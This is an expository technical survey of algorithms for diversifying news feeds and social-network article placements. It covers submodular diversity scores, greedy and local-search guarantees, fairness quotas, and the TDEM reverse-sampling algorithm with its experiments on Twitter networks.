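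Some scores favour a particular mixture of categories and give each further article in a category less weight. *Ordered Submodularity and its Applications to Diversifying Recommendations* (2022) considers *calibration*, which means matching the proportions of a list to those of the user's interests. One of its measures multiplies each category's target share by its share in the list, takes the square root of each product and adds up the results. If 80% of what a user reads comes from the left and 20% from the right, a list with the same split scores 1, an even split 0.95, and a list entirely from the left 0.89. The square root produces diminishing returns, and the paper proves that a greedy algorithm reaches at least half of the optimum even when the order of the list matters.

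However, for a user who reads only left-wing content, the best calibrated list contains only left-wing content. The theorem applies equally to a score that would leave her in a filter bubble.

### Coverage across all users' lists

*A New System-Wide Diversity Measure for Recommendations with Efficient Algorithms* (Antikacioglu, Bajpai and Ravi, 2018) counts the categories in each user's list and adds a second kind of coverage, the types of user who receive each item. Each count stops at a threshold. If the threshold is one user of each type, showing an article to a left-leaning reader adds 1, showing it to another left-leaning reader adds 0, and showing it to a right-leaning reader adds 1. Any count that stops at a threshold has diminishing returns, so the combined score is monotone and submodular.

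One half of this score can be high while the other is low. Suppose two left-leaning and two right-leaning users have one slot each, and there are two articles. If each article goes to one user from each side, both articles have an evenly mixed audience, but each user has seen only one article.

If no item belongs to two categories and no user to two types, a standard network-flow method finds the exact optimum quickly. Antikacioglu and colleagues mention that this could apply to news, with readers and articles both sorted by political alignment. When the categories overlap, the problem becomes NP-hard. They state that the greedy rule then guarantees 63% of the optimum, but with their caps per user it guarantees only half.

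They tested the rule on film ratings from about 5,800 users. With users grouped by age, one setting raised the share of films that appeared in at least one user's list of twenty from 39% to 56%. About 24% of recommendations still matched films that users had rated well in the held-out data. The results are encouraging, but the thresholds were based on what each person had already watched, so the experiment mostly tests variety within existing tastes.

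### From one user to a network

These tests all assumed that the articles a user sees are fixed. On a social network, the platform chooses user–article pairs, and what each user then sees depends on chance. Aslay and colleagues handle this with an argument that Kempe and colleagues had used for reach.

Suppose we toss all the coins in advance, one for each combination of an article and a link between a user and a follower. Each coin determines whether the article would cross that link if it reached it. One complete set of results is a *possible world*. Nothing is random within a possible world, so each pair either brings its article to a particular user or does not.

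Now take one user in one world, and add the same pair to a small allocation and to a larger one that contains it. There are three cases:

- The pair does not bring her the article. The gain is 0 both times.
- The pair brings her an article that is new to her both times. Under the larger allocation she has seen at least as much, so by submodularity the article adds no more.
- Under the larger allocation, the article had already reached her by another route. The gain there is 0, and under the smaller allocation it is at least 0 because her score is monotone.

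Because of the third case, submodularity alone would not be enough. If an article could lower a user's score, its gain could rise from a negative number to 0 as the allocation grew.

The expected total is a sum of these individual scores over all users and worlds, weighted by each world's probability. The inequalities that define monotonicity and submodularity still hold when multiplied by non-negative weights and added together, so the total is monotone and submodular too.

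With Ana and one follower at +0.5, there are two articles and so two coins:

| What reaches the follower | Probability | His range |
|---|---|---|
| Both articles | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 1.0 |
| Only the article at 0 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.5 |
| Only the article at +1 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0 |

The weighted sum is 0.45, which is what each follower added in the earlier example when Ana received both articles.

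The argument works for any individual score that passes both tests, including the coverage scores. It also works if a share goes to all of a user's followers at once, with one coin per user and article instead of one per link. But the probabilities of the worlds must not depend on the allocation. They do if reading one article makes Ana more likely to share another, and the argument then fails because the coins can't be tossed in advance.

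### The sum of pairwise distances

The best-known diversity measure in recommender research does not meet the theorem's conditions. It adds up, or averages, the distances between all pairs of items in a list. If Ana has seen nothing, showing her an article at 0 adds nothing to the sum. The same article adds 1 if she has seen an article at −1, and 2 if she has seen articles at −1 and +1. The gain from adding an article grows with the list, so the sum is *supermodular*, the opposite of submodular. The average is not even monotone, since articles at −1 and +1 have an average distance of 2, and adding one at 0 lowers it to 1.33.

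For a list of fixed length, the greedy rule still reaches at least half of the best possible sum because the distances obey the triangle inequality. The direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour through a third. Two articles that are far apart therefore cannot both be close to a third, so a list that contains neither must be some distance from at least one of them.

Borodin, Jain and colleagues (2012), in *Max-Sum Diversification, Monotone Submodular Functions and Dynamic Updates*, turn this into a proof. Suppose the best list *O* has *p* articles, and the rule has so far chosen *i* articles, none of them in *O*. For any two articles in *O* and any chosen article, the two distances to the chosen one add up to at least the distance between the two. Adding this up over all such triples counts each distance between *O* and the chosen articles *p* − 1 times:

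(*p* − 1) × (total distance between *O* and the chosen articles) ≥ *i* × (sum of distances within *O*)

At least one of the *p* articles in *O* would therefore add at least *i*/(*p*(*p* − 1)) of the optimal sum, and the rule's choice adds at least as much. Over the steps from *i* = 0 to *p* − 1, these shares add up to one half. The case where the two lists overlap takes more algebra but gives the same bound. The proof also extends to a score that adds a monotone submodular measure of quality, if the rule halves the weight on quality when choosing articles.

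With a general matroid, the greedy rule loses this guarantee. In an example adapted from theirs, Ana may see ten domestic articles, all at −1, and at most one of two foreign articles. One foreign article is also at −1 and has a quality bonus of 2.1. The other is at +1 and has no bonus. The rule picks the article with the bonus first, because no other first choice adds anything. It can then add only domestic articles, which are also at −1, so its total stays at 2.1. Choosing the other foreign article would have given a total of 20, because it is at a distance of 2 from each of the ten domestic articles. With a hundred domestic articles, the totals would be 2.1 and 200, so the rule guarantees no fixed share of the best possible total.

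Borodin and colleagues solve this by *local search*. Their algorithm starts from the best permitted pair of articles, fills the list, and then swaps one article at a time as long as the total rises. This restores the guarantee of one half, and in the example a single swap is enough. Zadicario and Milo (2026), in *Fast and Private Max-Sum Diversification*, speed up the search by checking only a random sample of the possible swaps at each step. They note that, under a standard hardness assumption, no fast method can guarantee more than one half for distances in general.

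Distances between leanings on a line are an easier special case. *Max-sum diversity via convex programming* (Cevallos, Eisenbrand and Zenklusen, 2015) gives a method for a class of distances that includes them, and it gets as close to the optimum as desired under any matroid. For a single user's list, this measure therefore has a better guarantee than the 63% available for submodular scores, even though it is not submodular. *Local Search for Max-Sum Diversification* (2016) notes that the method is impractical for large collections because it requires solving an optimisation problem with as many dimensions as there are items.

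None of these guarantees carries over to the allocation problem as a whole. If the platform adds up the distances within each user's list, the score never compares articles across users. An article in Ben's list then has a distance of 0 from two articles in Ana's list, even if those two are 2 apart, which violates the triangle inequality. With caps per user and no sharing between users, the platform could solve each list separately, but a cap on the total or sharing makes the lists depend on each other.

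### Which articles count, and for whom

The sum of distances can produce a strange feed even with a perfect algorithm. In *A Critical Reexamination of Intra-List Distance and Dispersion*, Ohsaka and Togashi (2023) scattered 1,000 points at random in an ellipse and used the greedy rule to pick 128 with a high average distance between them. All the chosen points lay in two tight groups at the left and right ends. On real film and magazine data, selecting by the same measure often produced near-duplicates.

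On a disputed issue, a list with a high average distance between items could contain several nearly identical articles from each extreme and none from anybody in between. *Dispersion*, the smallest distance between any two items in the list, avoids duplicates, but it can miss items that are very far apart, and it falls to almost 0 for long lists.

The table compares two possible lists for a user at 0. For the coverage score, the viewpoints are four equal bands of the line.

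| Measure | Articles at −1, −1, +1 and +1 | Articles at −1, −1/3, +1/3 and +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 2 | 2 |
| Squared-gap score | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Viewpoints covered | 2 | 4 |
| Sum of distances between articles | 8 | 6.67 |

The range score is the same for both lists, and the sum of distances is higher for the one with duplicates. A platform that wants people to encounter moderate positions should use the squared-gap score or coverage. The range may be good enough for a platform that only wants everyone to hear from the other side.

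The measure also affects which users receive articles. Without sharing, one article can raise the range of a user at −1 by 2, but that of a user at 0 by only 1. Under the squared-gap score, the largest possible gains are 0.5 and 0.125. Both scores therefore favour giving a first article to users at the extremes, and the squared-gap score does so more strongly. The sum of distances can concentrate placements on very few users. If a platform has four placements for two users, giving each user one article at −1 and one at +1 scores 2 + 2 = 4. Giving all four to one user, two at each end, scores 8 and leaves the other user with none.

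All of these scores also depend on which differences between articles someone chose to record. *Towards Multi-Aspect Diversification of News Recommendations Using Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives examples of news lists that vary in topic but frame every story in the same way, and of lists that vary in framing but stay on one topic. An article's leaning on one issue may capture neither kind of variety. Ten articles on a carbon tax could have leanings evenly spaced from −1 to +1 and all discuss only the price of petrol.

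## Should diversity be part of the score or a rule on the feed?

A platform that wants both reach and diversity can combine them in one score, or it can maximise reach and restrict what each feed may contain. With a combined score, the algorithm gives up diversity wherever the extra reach raises the score by more than the lost diversity lowers it. A rule applies to every feed, even if that reduces reach. The greedy guarantee holds for many versions of both approaches.

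### Adding reach and diversity together

The simplest combined score is a weighted sum:

*f*(*S*) = reach(*S*) + *w* × diversity(*S*)

The weight *w* is the number of extra readers that one unit of diversity is worth. If both parts are monotone and submodular and *w* is not negative, the guarantee of one half applies to the sum. Antikacioglu and colleagues build their score this way, adding the predicted relevance of all the recommendations to their two coverage counts, each with a weight the platform chooses.

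The guarantee covers only the sum of reach and weighted diversity, not each term separately. Suppose a platform has one slot and two articles. The first has a reach of 10 and a diversity of 0, and the second has a reach of 1 and a diversity of 8. If the weight on diversity, *w*, is 1, the first article scores 10 and the second scores 9, so even an algorithm that always finds the exact optimum would choose an allocation with no diversity. The second article scores higher once *w* exceeds 1.125, but choosing it reduces reach by 90%.

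Adding a compromise article doesn't help. Suppose a third article has a reach of 5 and a diversity of 3.5. When *w* is 1.125, the first two articles score 10 and the third scores 8.9. The first beats the third at every lower weight and the second beats it at every higher weight, so no weight selects the third, even though it is the best choice for a platform that wants a diversity of at least 3 and as much reach as possible. With thousands of placements, the totals usually change more gradually, because a small increase in *w* changes only some of the placements.

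### The exchange rate inside the range score

The range score of Aslay and colleagues has no explicit weight, but it still trades off how many users see a range of views against how wide each user's range is. Giving 100 users a range of 0.2 adds 20 to the score, and so does giving ten users a range of 2, the whole width of the debate. This trade-off follows from adding up the ranges, and a platform might well prefer a different one.

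It could change the rate by transforming each user's range before adding. If it took square roots, the 100 users would score 44.7 and the ten users 14.1. If it squared the ranges, the 100 users would score 4 and the ten users 40.

Only the square root is certain to keep the score submodular, because applying an increasing function with diminishing returns to a monotone submodular score always gives another monotone submodular score. Squaring can break submodularity. For a user at 0, an article at +1 raises the squared range from 0 to 1 if she has seen nothing, but from 1 to 4 if she has already seen an article at −1. Counting the users whose range exceeds 1 can also break it, since the article at +1 adds nothing by itself but adds 1 after the article at −1. A platform can therefore favour small changes for many people and keep the guarantee, but it generally loses the guarantee if it favours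 large changes for a few.

### Who gets the reach

A high total can come almost entirely from well-connected people. In *Group-Fairness in Influence Maximization*, Tsang, Wilder and colleagues (2019) studied this using four social networks of 60 to 70 people each, from HIV prevention work among homeless young people in the United States. An algorithm chose 15 people to receive information first, and everyone who received it passed it to each contact with probability 0.1. When the researchers grouped people by sexual orientation, the greedy rule reached almost nobody in the worst-served group. It picked one member of a minority group in one run and none in the others.

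Tsang and colleagues propose two standards of fairness. The *maximin* standard maximises the proportion of people reached in whichever group has the lowest proportion. The second standard requires that each group be reached at least as well as it could be on its own, with placements in proportion to its size and only the links among its own members. Maximin can use many placements on a poorly connected group for little gain, while the second standard entitles a well-connected group to more reach.

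Neither standard gives a submodular score, and the greedy rule can fail badly. Suppose there are two groups and two placements. One user's shares reach everyone in the first group, a second user's reach everyone in the second, and a third user's reach 1% of each. If the score is the lower of the two groups' reach, the rule picks the third user first, because either of the others alone would leave one group at zero. Whatever it picks next, the score stays at 1%, whereas choosing the first two users would have scored 100%.

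*Robust Submodular Observation Selection* (Krause, McMahan and colleagues, 2008) studies how to maximise the lowest of several submodular scores, such as in placing sensors. It proves that, under the standard hardness assumption, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed share of the optimum if there can be as many scores as placements.

Their own algorithm avoids this problem by exceeding the cap on placements when necessary, which lets it match the best possible minimum score. It guesses a target, counts each group's score only up to that target, and adds up the results. This sum is submodular, and a group that has reached the target adds nothing more to it, so the greedy rule then chooses users who raise the other groups' scores. In the example above, with a target of 100%, it would choose the first two users.

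When there are few groups compared with placements, an algorithm by Tsang and colleagues keeps to the cap and reaches close to 63% of every group's target at once, provided that some allocation meets all the targets. It allows a cap on total placements but not caps per user. The method works for any monotone submodular scores, so a platform could replace the groups with reach and diversity. The platform would set a target for each instead of a weight, and the guarantee would cover both separately.

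*Efficient Approximation Algorithms for Fair Influence Maximization under Maximin Constraint* (2025) offers a faster method that finds good placements for each group and then chooses among them. In general, its guarantee is about 63% divided by the number of groups, or 16% for four groups. If the groups have no links between them, the guarantee is about 63%.

### Caps on what a feed may contain

Suppose a platform allows at most 100,000 placements in total, four per user, and three from the same side in any user's feed. These caps are nested, since a user's left-wing articles are part of her feed and her feed is part of the whole allocation. They therefore form a laminar matroid, and the guarantee of one half applies. A platform can also combine the two approaches, for example by maximising the range score under these caps, with the same guarantee.

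But these caps force variety only when a feed is full. If the platform is short of placements, it can show a user three left-wing articles and stop. The caps also don't count what friends share, so a user whose four placements are balanced may still see twenty more articles from one side.

Expressing the cap as a percentage doesn't solve the first problem. A limit of 75% from one side permits a feed of three left-wing articles and one right-wing article, but not the three left-wing articles alone, so some subsets of permitted feeds are not permitted. It also rules out every feed with a single article, so the greedy rule could not start.

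Percentages do work if the platform picks each article at random. *An Algorithmic Framework to Control Bias in Bandit-based Personalization* (Celis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2018) considers a system that draws articles from a probability distribution and adjusts it after every click. Without limits, the distribution tends to settle on the type of content the user clicks most, so the paper sets a minimum and a maximum probability for each type. For example, if Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning articles each have a maximum of 75%, a Republican's feed has at least 25% Democratic-leaning articles on average. The system can personalise freely within each type.

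Their score is the expected number of clicks, which is additive across articles. If the types are separate or nested, a simple greedy method therefore finds the exact best distribution for given click rates. That guarantee would not carry over to a score that depends on which articles appear together, as the range score does.

### Limiting how many users receive an article

A platform might also cap the number of users who receive each article, so that one publisher cannot take most of the slots. Each assignment of an article to a user then counts towards both the article's cap and the user's cap. The two kinds of cap together need not form a matroid, as the earlier example with Ana, Ben and two articles showed, and the greedy guarantee falls from one half to one third.

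The rule can get close to that third. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo have one slot each, each of three articles may go to one user, and the score is the number of people reached:

| Placement | People who see the article |
|---|---|
| *y* to Ana | A group of 101, including Ana and Cleo |
| *z* to Cleo | 100 of the same 101, including Ana and Cleo |
| *x* to Ana | Ana and 99 people outside the group |
| *y* to Ben | Ben and 99 others outside the group |
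| Any other | Only the user who receives it |

The greedy rule first gives *y* to Ana. This fills her slot, so she can't have *x*, and it uses up *y*, so Ben can't have it. Giving *z* to Cleo would now add nothing, because *y* has already reached the same people. The rule can now reach only one more person, Ben, for a total of 102. Giving *x* to Ana, *y* to Ben and *z* to Cleo would have reached 299, so the rule gets 34% of the optimum. Without the cap per article, it would have given *y* to Ben as well and reached 201.

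A local search method guarantees almost half the optimal value under two matroids, but Mahabadi, Sarkar and Tarnawski (2026), in *Improved Algorithms for Fair Matroid Submodular Maximization*, considered it impractical and used the greedy rule in their experiments.

### Minimum quotas

A platform may prefer to require at least one article from each side. These minimums break the subset property, because a feed that meets them has subsets that don't. A greedy rule that enforces only the caps can also fill all its slots before it meets the minimums.

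El Halabi, Mitrović and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness in Streaming Submodular Maximization*, repair this by letting the rule add an item only if it could still meet every quota afterwards. Suppose there are *k* slots and each group *c* has a minimum ℓ*c* and a maximum *u*c. A set *S* with *n*c items from each group can still be completed if no *n*c exceeds *u*c, and

the sum, over groups, of the larger of *n*c and ℓ*c* ≤ *k*

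The sum is the number of slots already filled plus the number the platform must keep free. Suppose Ana has four slots and must receive at least one article each from the left, the centre and the right. After two left-wing articles, the sum is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. A third would raise it to 5, which is more than her four slots, so the platform must fill the last two with one article from the centre and one from the right.

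El Halabi and colleagues prove that the sets that can still be extended to meet all the quotas form a matroid. For a monotone score, the greedy rule therefore reaches at least half of the best score possible under those quotas. To cover many users, the platform can treat each user's articles from each side as a separate group.

This requires enough placements to meet every user's quota. The fracking network has about 374,000 users, so 50 placements would be far too few. The platform could still require that at least 20 of the 50 be right-wing articles. But the simple repair doesn't work for this quota, because it applies across users while the caps apply to each user separately. The repair also fails if articles can belong to several groups, such as right-wing, local and about energy. When an article can belong to three or more groups, even deciding whether any allocation meets the quotas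 is NP-hard.

The known algorithms for enforcing quotas on top of an arbitrary matroid all involve some compromise. *Fairness in Streaming Submodular Maximization over a Matroid Constraint* (El Halabi, Fusco and colleagues, 2023) guarantees only half of each quota, rounded down, so a quota of one article becomes zero. Without its memory limits, the same approach gives almost a quarter of the best possible score. *Fairness in Submodular Maximization over a Matroid Constraint* (2023) reaches 63% of the best possible score on average, but it also meets each group's minimum and maximum only on average.

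Mahabadi and colleagues respect every cap exactly and let the platform choose how to trade the score against the quotas. For any ε between 0 and 1, each group receives on average at least 1 − ε of its quota, and the expected score is at least 0.499 × ε of the optimum:

| ε | Guaranteed share of each quota, on average | Guaranteed share of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
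| 0.8 | 20% | 40% |

Their algorithm starts with two allocations, one with a high score that may miss the quotas and one that meets the quotas but may score poorly. It finds separate chains of swaps, each of which would bring the first allocation one step closer to the second without breaking a cap. It applies one chain at random and repeats the process until it has made about a fraction 1 − ε of the necessary steps. Because the chains remove different items, applying a random one lowers the score only slightly on average. The random choice also ensures that no group is certain to miss out.

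The optimum in the table is the best score that respects the caps but ignores the quotas, and some loss relative to it is unavoidable. Suppose Ana can receive only article *x*, Ben can receive *x* or *y*, each has one slot, and each article must go to exactly one of them. Giving *x* to Ben is worth 1 and the other placements are worth nothing. The only way to meet the quotas is to give *x* to Ana and *y* to Ben, which scores 0, while the optimum is 1. It is an open question whether a fast algorithm can meet every quota exactly and still guarantee a fixed share of the best score possible when all the quotas are met.

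The algorithm did much better in experiments than these guarantees suggest. In one test, it selected films under caps for each decade and quotas for 18 genres, and scored fairly close to a greedy algorithm that ignored the quotas. A method that always met the quotas in full scored noticeably worse.

### What diversity costs in reach

The two approaches spread the loss of reach differently across feeds. Suppose Ana and Ben have four slots each, and the articles with the most reach are all left-wing. Replacing Ana's fourth article with a right-wing one loses 4 readers, and doing the same for Ben loses 19. If the score includes a bonus worth 10 readers for the first right-wing article in each feed, only Ana's feed changes. A rule that requires one right-wing article in each feed changes both and loses 23 readers.

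A weight therefore adds diversity where it reduces reach least, which gives more diversity in total for the same loss of reach. But showing Ben a right-wing article may reduce reach a lot precisely because the people around him share only left-wing articles. If the aim is to break up filter bubbles, the platform most needs to show such articles to users like him, and only a rule or a much larger weight would make it do so. Even under a rule, though, a platform that maximises reach will probably choose the mildest right-wing article for him, because it spreads best.

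In theory, fairness rules can eliminate almost all of the reach. Tsang and colleagues describe a network in which one group's only member has a single contact, and all other links go to one hub. Suppose there is one placement, the hub has 1,000 contacts, and each link works with probability 0.1. Choosing the hub reaches 101 people on average but can never reach the small group. The maximin standard requires a placement in the isolated pair, which reaches 1.1 people on average. *Fairness in Influence Maximization through Randomization* (2020) shows that even when placements are chosen at random, the loss of reach can still grow in proportion to the size of the network.

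Fairness rules usually reduce reach less on real networks. In the networks of homeless young people, reach without a fairness rule was only 5% to 15% higher than with one. Tsang and colleagues also simulated networks of 500 people for an obesity programme in California. When the groups were regions, reach was over 40% higher without the maximin rule than with it. The 2025 maximin method with the 16% guarantee lost 2% to 4% of total reach on one test network and 14% to 20% on another. The loss seems to depend heavily on how separate the groups are, so a platform would have to measure it on its own network.

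For feeds, most of the evidence concerns clicks or predicted interest, not reach through sharing. In one simulation by Celis and colleagues, users were 10 percentage points less likely to click on articles from the side they liked less. Guaranteeing each side a quarter of the feed lowered the click rate by about 2.5 points, from roughly 82%. Celis and colleagues also used ratings from 21 news readers, sorted articles by topic, and pessimistically assumed that readers got nothing from topics they had never read. Strict limits then greatly reduced what readers got from the feed, while moderate limits reduced it much less.

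### Why accuracy and diversity seem to conflict

Diversity seems to reduce accuracy partly because of how researchers measure accuracy. Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, point out that standard measures add up the value of every recommended item, although people usually use only a few. They consider a user who wants a romance film with probability 0.7 and an action film with probability 0.3. Films of the wrong genre are worth nothing to her, and the values of films in the right genre follow an exponential distribution, here with an average of 1.

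Suppose a system recommends ten films to a user. Ten romances have an expected total value of 7, while seven romances and three action films have a total of 5.8, which is 17% lower. But if she watches only the best film on the list, the expected value is 2.05 for the ten romances and 2.37 for the mixed list. The mixed list is now about 15% better because an eighth romance adds little to the first seven, while an action film helps if she wants action tonight.

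The best amount of variety depends on how the films' values are distributed. If they are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, the best long list is about 60% romance. If a few films are far better than the rest, it is worth searching longer within the likelier genre, so the best list is less diverse.

This argument supports variety only among things the user might want. If a reader never wants right-wing articles, the best list for her in this model contains none. A platform that wants her to see some anyway still needs a diversity weight in the score or a rule on the feed.

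Experiments give mixed results on whether more diversity means less accuracy. *Understanding Diversity in Session-Based Recommendation* (2022) tested a system with an adjustable balance between the two. In some cases, raising one lowered the other. But on data from two online shops, one adjustment made both worse and another improved both.

For news, *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) found that a more varied pool of articles often made the top of the list less accurate, but could improve the ranking as a whole. It also notes that the usual test data record readers' reactions only to articles the original system showed them, so nobody knows whether they would have liked the others. Such data can therefore overstate how much diversity reduces accuracy.

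A much larger experiment avoids this problem but measures a different kind of variety. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) followed 8.5 million Netflix subscribers for 60 days, comparing a frozen version of the recommender with one the company kept improving. The improved version increased viewing and shifted it from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones, with little effect on niche titles. Better predictions thus made viewing more varied across the catalogue, but each subscriber could still have watched as narrow a range as before. The study did not look at political viewpoints.

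### Who chooses the weight or the quota

A weight is hard to debate in public, because few people have a view on how many readers one unit of range is worth. Most people can understand a rule that at least a fifth of a feed must come from each side. An outsider with access to the feeds and the labels could also check whether the platform follows the rule.

One option is to let users set the limits on their own feeds. Kapoor, Keswani and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced News Using Constrained Bandit-based Personalization*, built a news search engine with sliders for the minimum and maximum share of liberal articles, set by default to 20% and 80%. If a user clicked only on liberal articles, an ordinary feed shown for comparison could become entirely liberal, while the balanced feed stopped at the maximum. *Controlling Polarization in Personalization* (2019) also lets users set the limits. This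 suits the liberal case for diversity, which treats variety as a matter of individual choice, better than the deliberative case, because people who want to avoid opposing views can set the minimum to zero. Kapoor and colleagues say that asking users may not always be feasible or desirable, and they leave open how else to set the limits.

In *Disincentivizing Polarization in Social Networks*, Borgs, Chayes and Ikeokwu (2023) require each user's chance of seeing a type of content to be at least γ times the average across all users, where γ is a number from 0 to 1. If right-wing articles make up 30% of what the platform shows overall and γ is 0.5, they must make up at least 15% of every user's feed. In tests on real preference data, users shared the burden of diversification and lost little of what they valued. The platform only has to decide how far a feed may fall below the average, not how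 much of each viewpoint is appropriate. But the average reflects existing tastes, so if a minority viewpoint makes up only 2% of what the platform shows, the same rule guarantees it just 1% of each feed.

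## How is the greedy rule run on a large network?

The greedy rule compares the marginal gains of all remaining pairs before every placement. On a large network, even one of these gains is too hard to calculate exactly, so Aslay and colleagues run the rule on a random sample of users and sharing outcomes.

### Why the plain rule is too slow

Calculating an article's expected reach exactly is *#P-hard*, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Požar (2026), in *Highly Scalable Influence Maximization*, proves this even for the case where sharing stops after three steps.

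Suppose Ana shares an article, and each of her followers receives it with probability one half. Those who receive it always pass it on to their own followers, each of whom passes it to Ben with probability one half. Ben misses the article if every path from Ana to him includes a failed share. To calculate how likely this is, we have to count the combinations of successful and failed shares in which it happens, which is #P-hard. If sharing stops after two steps, the exact calculation is fast.

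A platform can instead average many simulations of the sharing. But the largest network that Aslay and colleagues used has 481,523 users, which with 25 articles gives about 12 million user-article pairs. Fifty placements would require about 600 million estimates, each averaged over many simulations.

Submodularity lets the rule skip some of this work, because a pair's gain can never rise and an old estimate is therefore still an upper limit. If one pair's current gain is higher than the old gains of all the others, the rule can choose it without updating the rest. CELF, a method from 2007, works this way, but it must still estimate all 12 million gains before the first placement.

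### Working backwards from the reader

In 2014, Borgs, Brautbar, Chayes and Lucier introduced *reverse sampling* for influence maximisation. Instead of simulating whom a given user would reach, it picks a random user and finds everyone who could have reached her. Aslay and colleagues extended this to several articles in an algorithm called TDEM, short for Two-phase Diversity Exposure Maximization. It produces each sample in three steps:

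1. Pick a user at random.
2. For each article, toss a coin for every link through which she could receive it, using that link's sharing probability. Trace the successful links back to the people at the other end, and repeat from there until there is nobody new.
3. Record every user–article pair that would have brought an article to her.

For example, suppose the articles are at 0 and +1 and the algorithm picks Ben, one of Ana's ten followers. The coin for the article at 0 succeeds and the coin for the article at +1 fails. The sample then contains three pairs: Ben with each article, and Ana with the article at 0. If the platform had shown Ana the article at 0, Ben would have seen it and had a range of 0.5. If it had shown her only the article at +1, he would have seen nothing.

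To estimate an allocation's score, the algorithm works out what the chosen user would have scored in each sample, takes the average and multiplies it by the number of users. With *n* users and θ samples:

estimated score of *A* = (*n*/θ) × the sum, over samples, of *f*(the articles that *A* brings to that sample's user)

This estimate is *unbiased*, meaning it is correct on average. If the platform shows Ana the article at 0, the sampled user is Ana with probability 1/11, which gives a score of 0.5, and a follower with probability 10/11, which gives 0.4 on average. The overall average is 4.5/11, and multiplying by 11 gives 4.5, the same score as before.

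The algorithm can reuse the same samples for every pair and placement, so it does not have to simulate sharing again. Adding a pair can change the score only in samples that contain it. The estimated score is an average of monotone submodular scores, so the greedy rule always gets at least half of the best possible *estimated* score.

With a single article and reach as the score, a sample can be ignored once the allocation includes one of its pairs, because the sampled user has been reached. With the exposure score, a different article might still raise that user's score, so TDEM must keep track of the leanings each sampled user has seen. The two extremes are enough for the range score, but the squared-gap score of the 2021 revision requires all of them.

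### How many samples are enough

The sample must be large enough to give an accurate estimate for every allocation the rule might choose. Aslay and colleagues require each estimate to be within ε/2 times the optimal score, where ε is a number the platform chooses. The greedy allocation's true score is then at least ½ − ε times the optimal score.

This follows from the guarantee on the sample, where the greedy allocation scores at least half as much as the truly optimal allocation. The sample may underestimate the optimal allocation's value by ε/2 of the optimum, which lowers the guarantee by half that amount, ε/4. It may also overestimate the greedy allocation's value by ε/2 of the optimum. The total loss is at most ¾ε of the optimum, which the paper rounds up to ε.

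For scores between 0 and 1, the following number of samples is enough, with a probability of failure of at most 1/*n*:

θ ≥ 4(6 + ε)(ln *M* + ln 2*n*) / (3ε² × *a*)

Here *M* is the number of ways to choose the placements from all the pairs, and *a* is the average score per user under the best allocation. *M* appears because the estimates must be accurate for all these allocations at once. The logarithm of *M* grows almost in proportion to the number of placements.

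The formula requires more samples when the best average score is low, because few randomly chosen users are then within reach of any useful placement. On the largest network, with 50 placements and ε = 0.2, it gives about 1.15 million samples if the best average score is 0.122, and about 141 million if that score is 0.001.

All the experiments used ε = 0.2, which lowers the stated guarantee from 50% of the optimum to 30%. Without the rounding, the proof gives 35%. Reducing ε to 0.05 would raise the stated guarantee to 45% but require about 16 times as many samples.

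The platform does not know the best average, so TDEM first finds a lower bound on it. It tests whether the average could be at least 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on. For each value, it adds samples and runs the greedy rule, and it stops when the estimated score is high enough to support that value. It then uses the bound to calculate how many samples it needs, adds the missing ones and makes the final placements.

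This step leaves a gap in TDEM's proof. TDEM adapts the step from an earlier algorithm called IMM, and Chen (2018), in *An Issue in the Martingale Analysis of the Influence Maximization Algorithm IMM*, points out that IMM's accuracy bound holds only for a number of samples fixed in advance. Both algorithms use their samples to set the number, then use the same samples to make their choice. One of Chen's repairs is to discard the samples once their number is settled and draw new ones, which makes IMM slightly slower. Chen gives no evidence that IMM chooses badly in practice.

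### Testing TDEM on 17 networks

The 2021 revision tests TDEM on 17 networks with between 140 and 481,523 users. Three are networks of computer scientists around a well-known researcher, whose "leanings" come from where they publish. The other 14 come from Twitter and include networks of people discussing Brexit, abortion and fracking. Every test uses 25 articles, with leanings evenly spaced from −1 to +1. The platform can make five placements on the six smallest networks, with at most one per user, and 50 on the others, with at most five per user.

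On ten networks, the probability of sharing was 0.25 × *e*^(−*d*), where *d* is again the distance from the article's leaning to the sharer's or the follower's, whichever is larger. The probability fell from 0.25 when both users' leanings matched the article's to 0.034 when either user was at the opposite end of the scale from the article.

Aslay and colleagues compared TDEM with three simple rules. All three start with the user who has the most links, fill her slots and move on to the next:

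- MIN-VAR gives each user articles with leanings as similar to one another as possible.
- MAX-VAR gives each user articles with leanings as different from one another as possible.
- MYOPIC gives each user the articles that most increase her own score, ignoring sharing.

When each user can receive only one article, MIN-VAR and MAX-VAR should score the same, because a single article has no variance. Their reported scores differ, so the program probably also used something else, such as the user's own leaning.

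TDEM had the highest score on 15 networks, tied for the highest on another (to three decimal places), and was beaten on one. The table shows the average score per user, on a scale from 0 to 1, for eight of the networks. The last column is the average that the squared-gap formula gives when nobody sees any articles.

| Network | Users | Placements | Best simple rule | TDEM | No articles, by formula |
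|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Twitter network | 481,523 | 50 | 0.051 | 0.122 | 0.305 |
| Smaller version of the same network | 5,454 | 50 | 0.202 | 0.323 | 0.240 |
| People linked to two opposed Twitter users | 577 | 5 | 0.449 | 0.433 | 0.320 |
| Computer scientists around one researcher | 342 | 5 | 0.129 | 0.167 | 0.290 |
| US election | 23,816 | 50 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.125 |
| Abortion | 279,505 | 50 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.100 |
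| Obamacare | 334,617 | 50 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.195 |
| Fracking | 374,403 | 50 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.195 |

On the largest network, TDEM scored more than twice as high as the best simple rule. But the sharing probabilities there did not depend on leanings, since each user received an article from a given contact with probability 1 divided by the number of accounts she followed. The result shows that TDEM can handle a network of this size, but it does not test how well the algorithm balances reach against variety.

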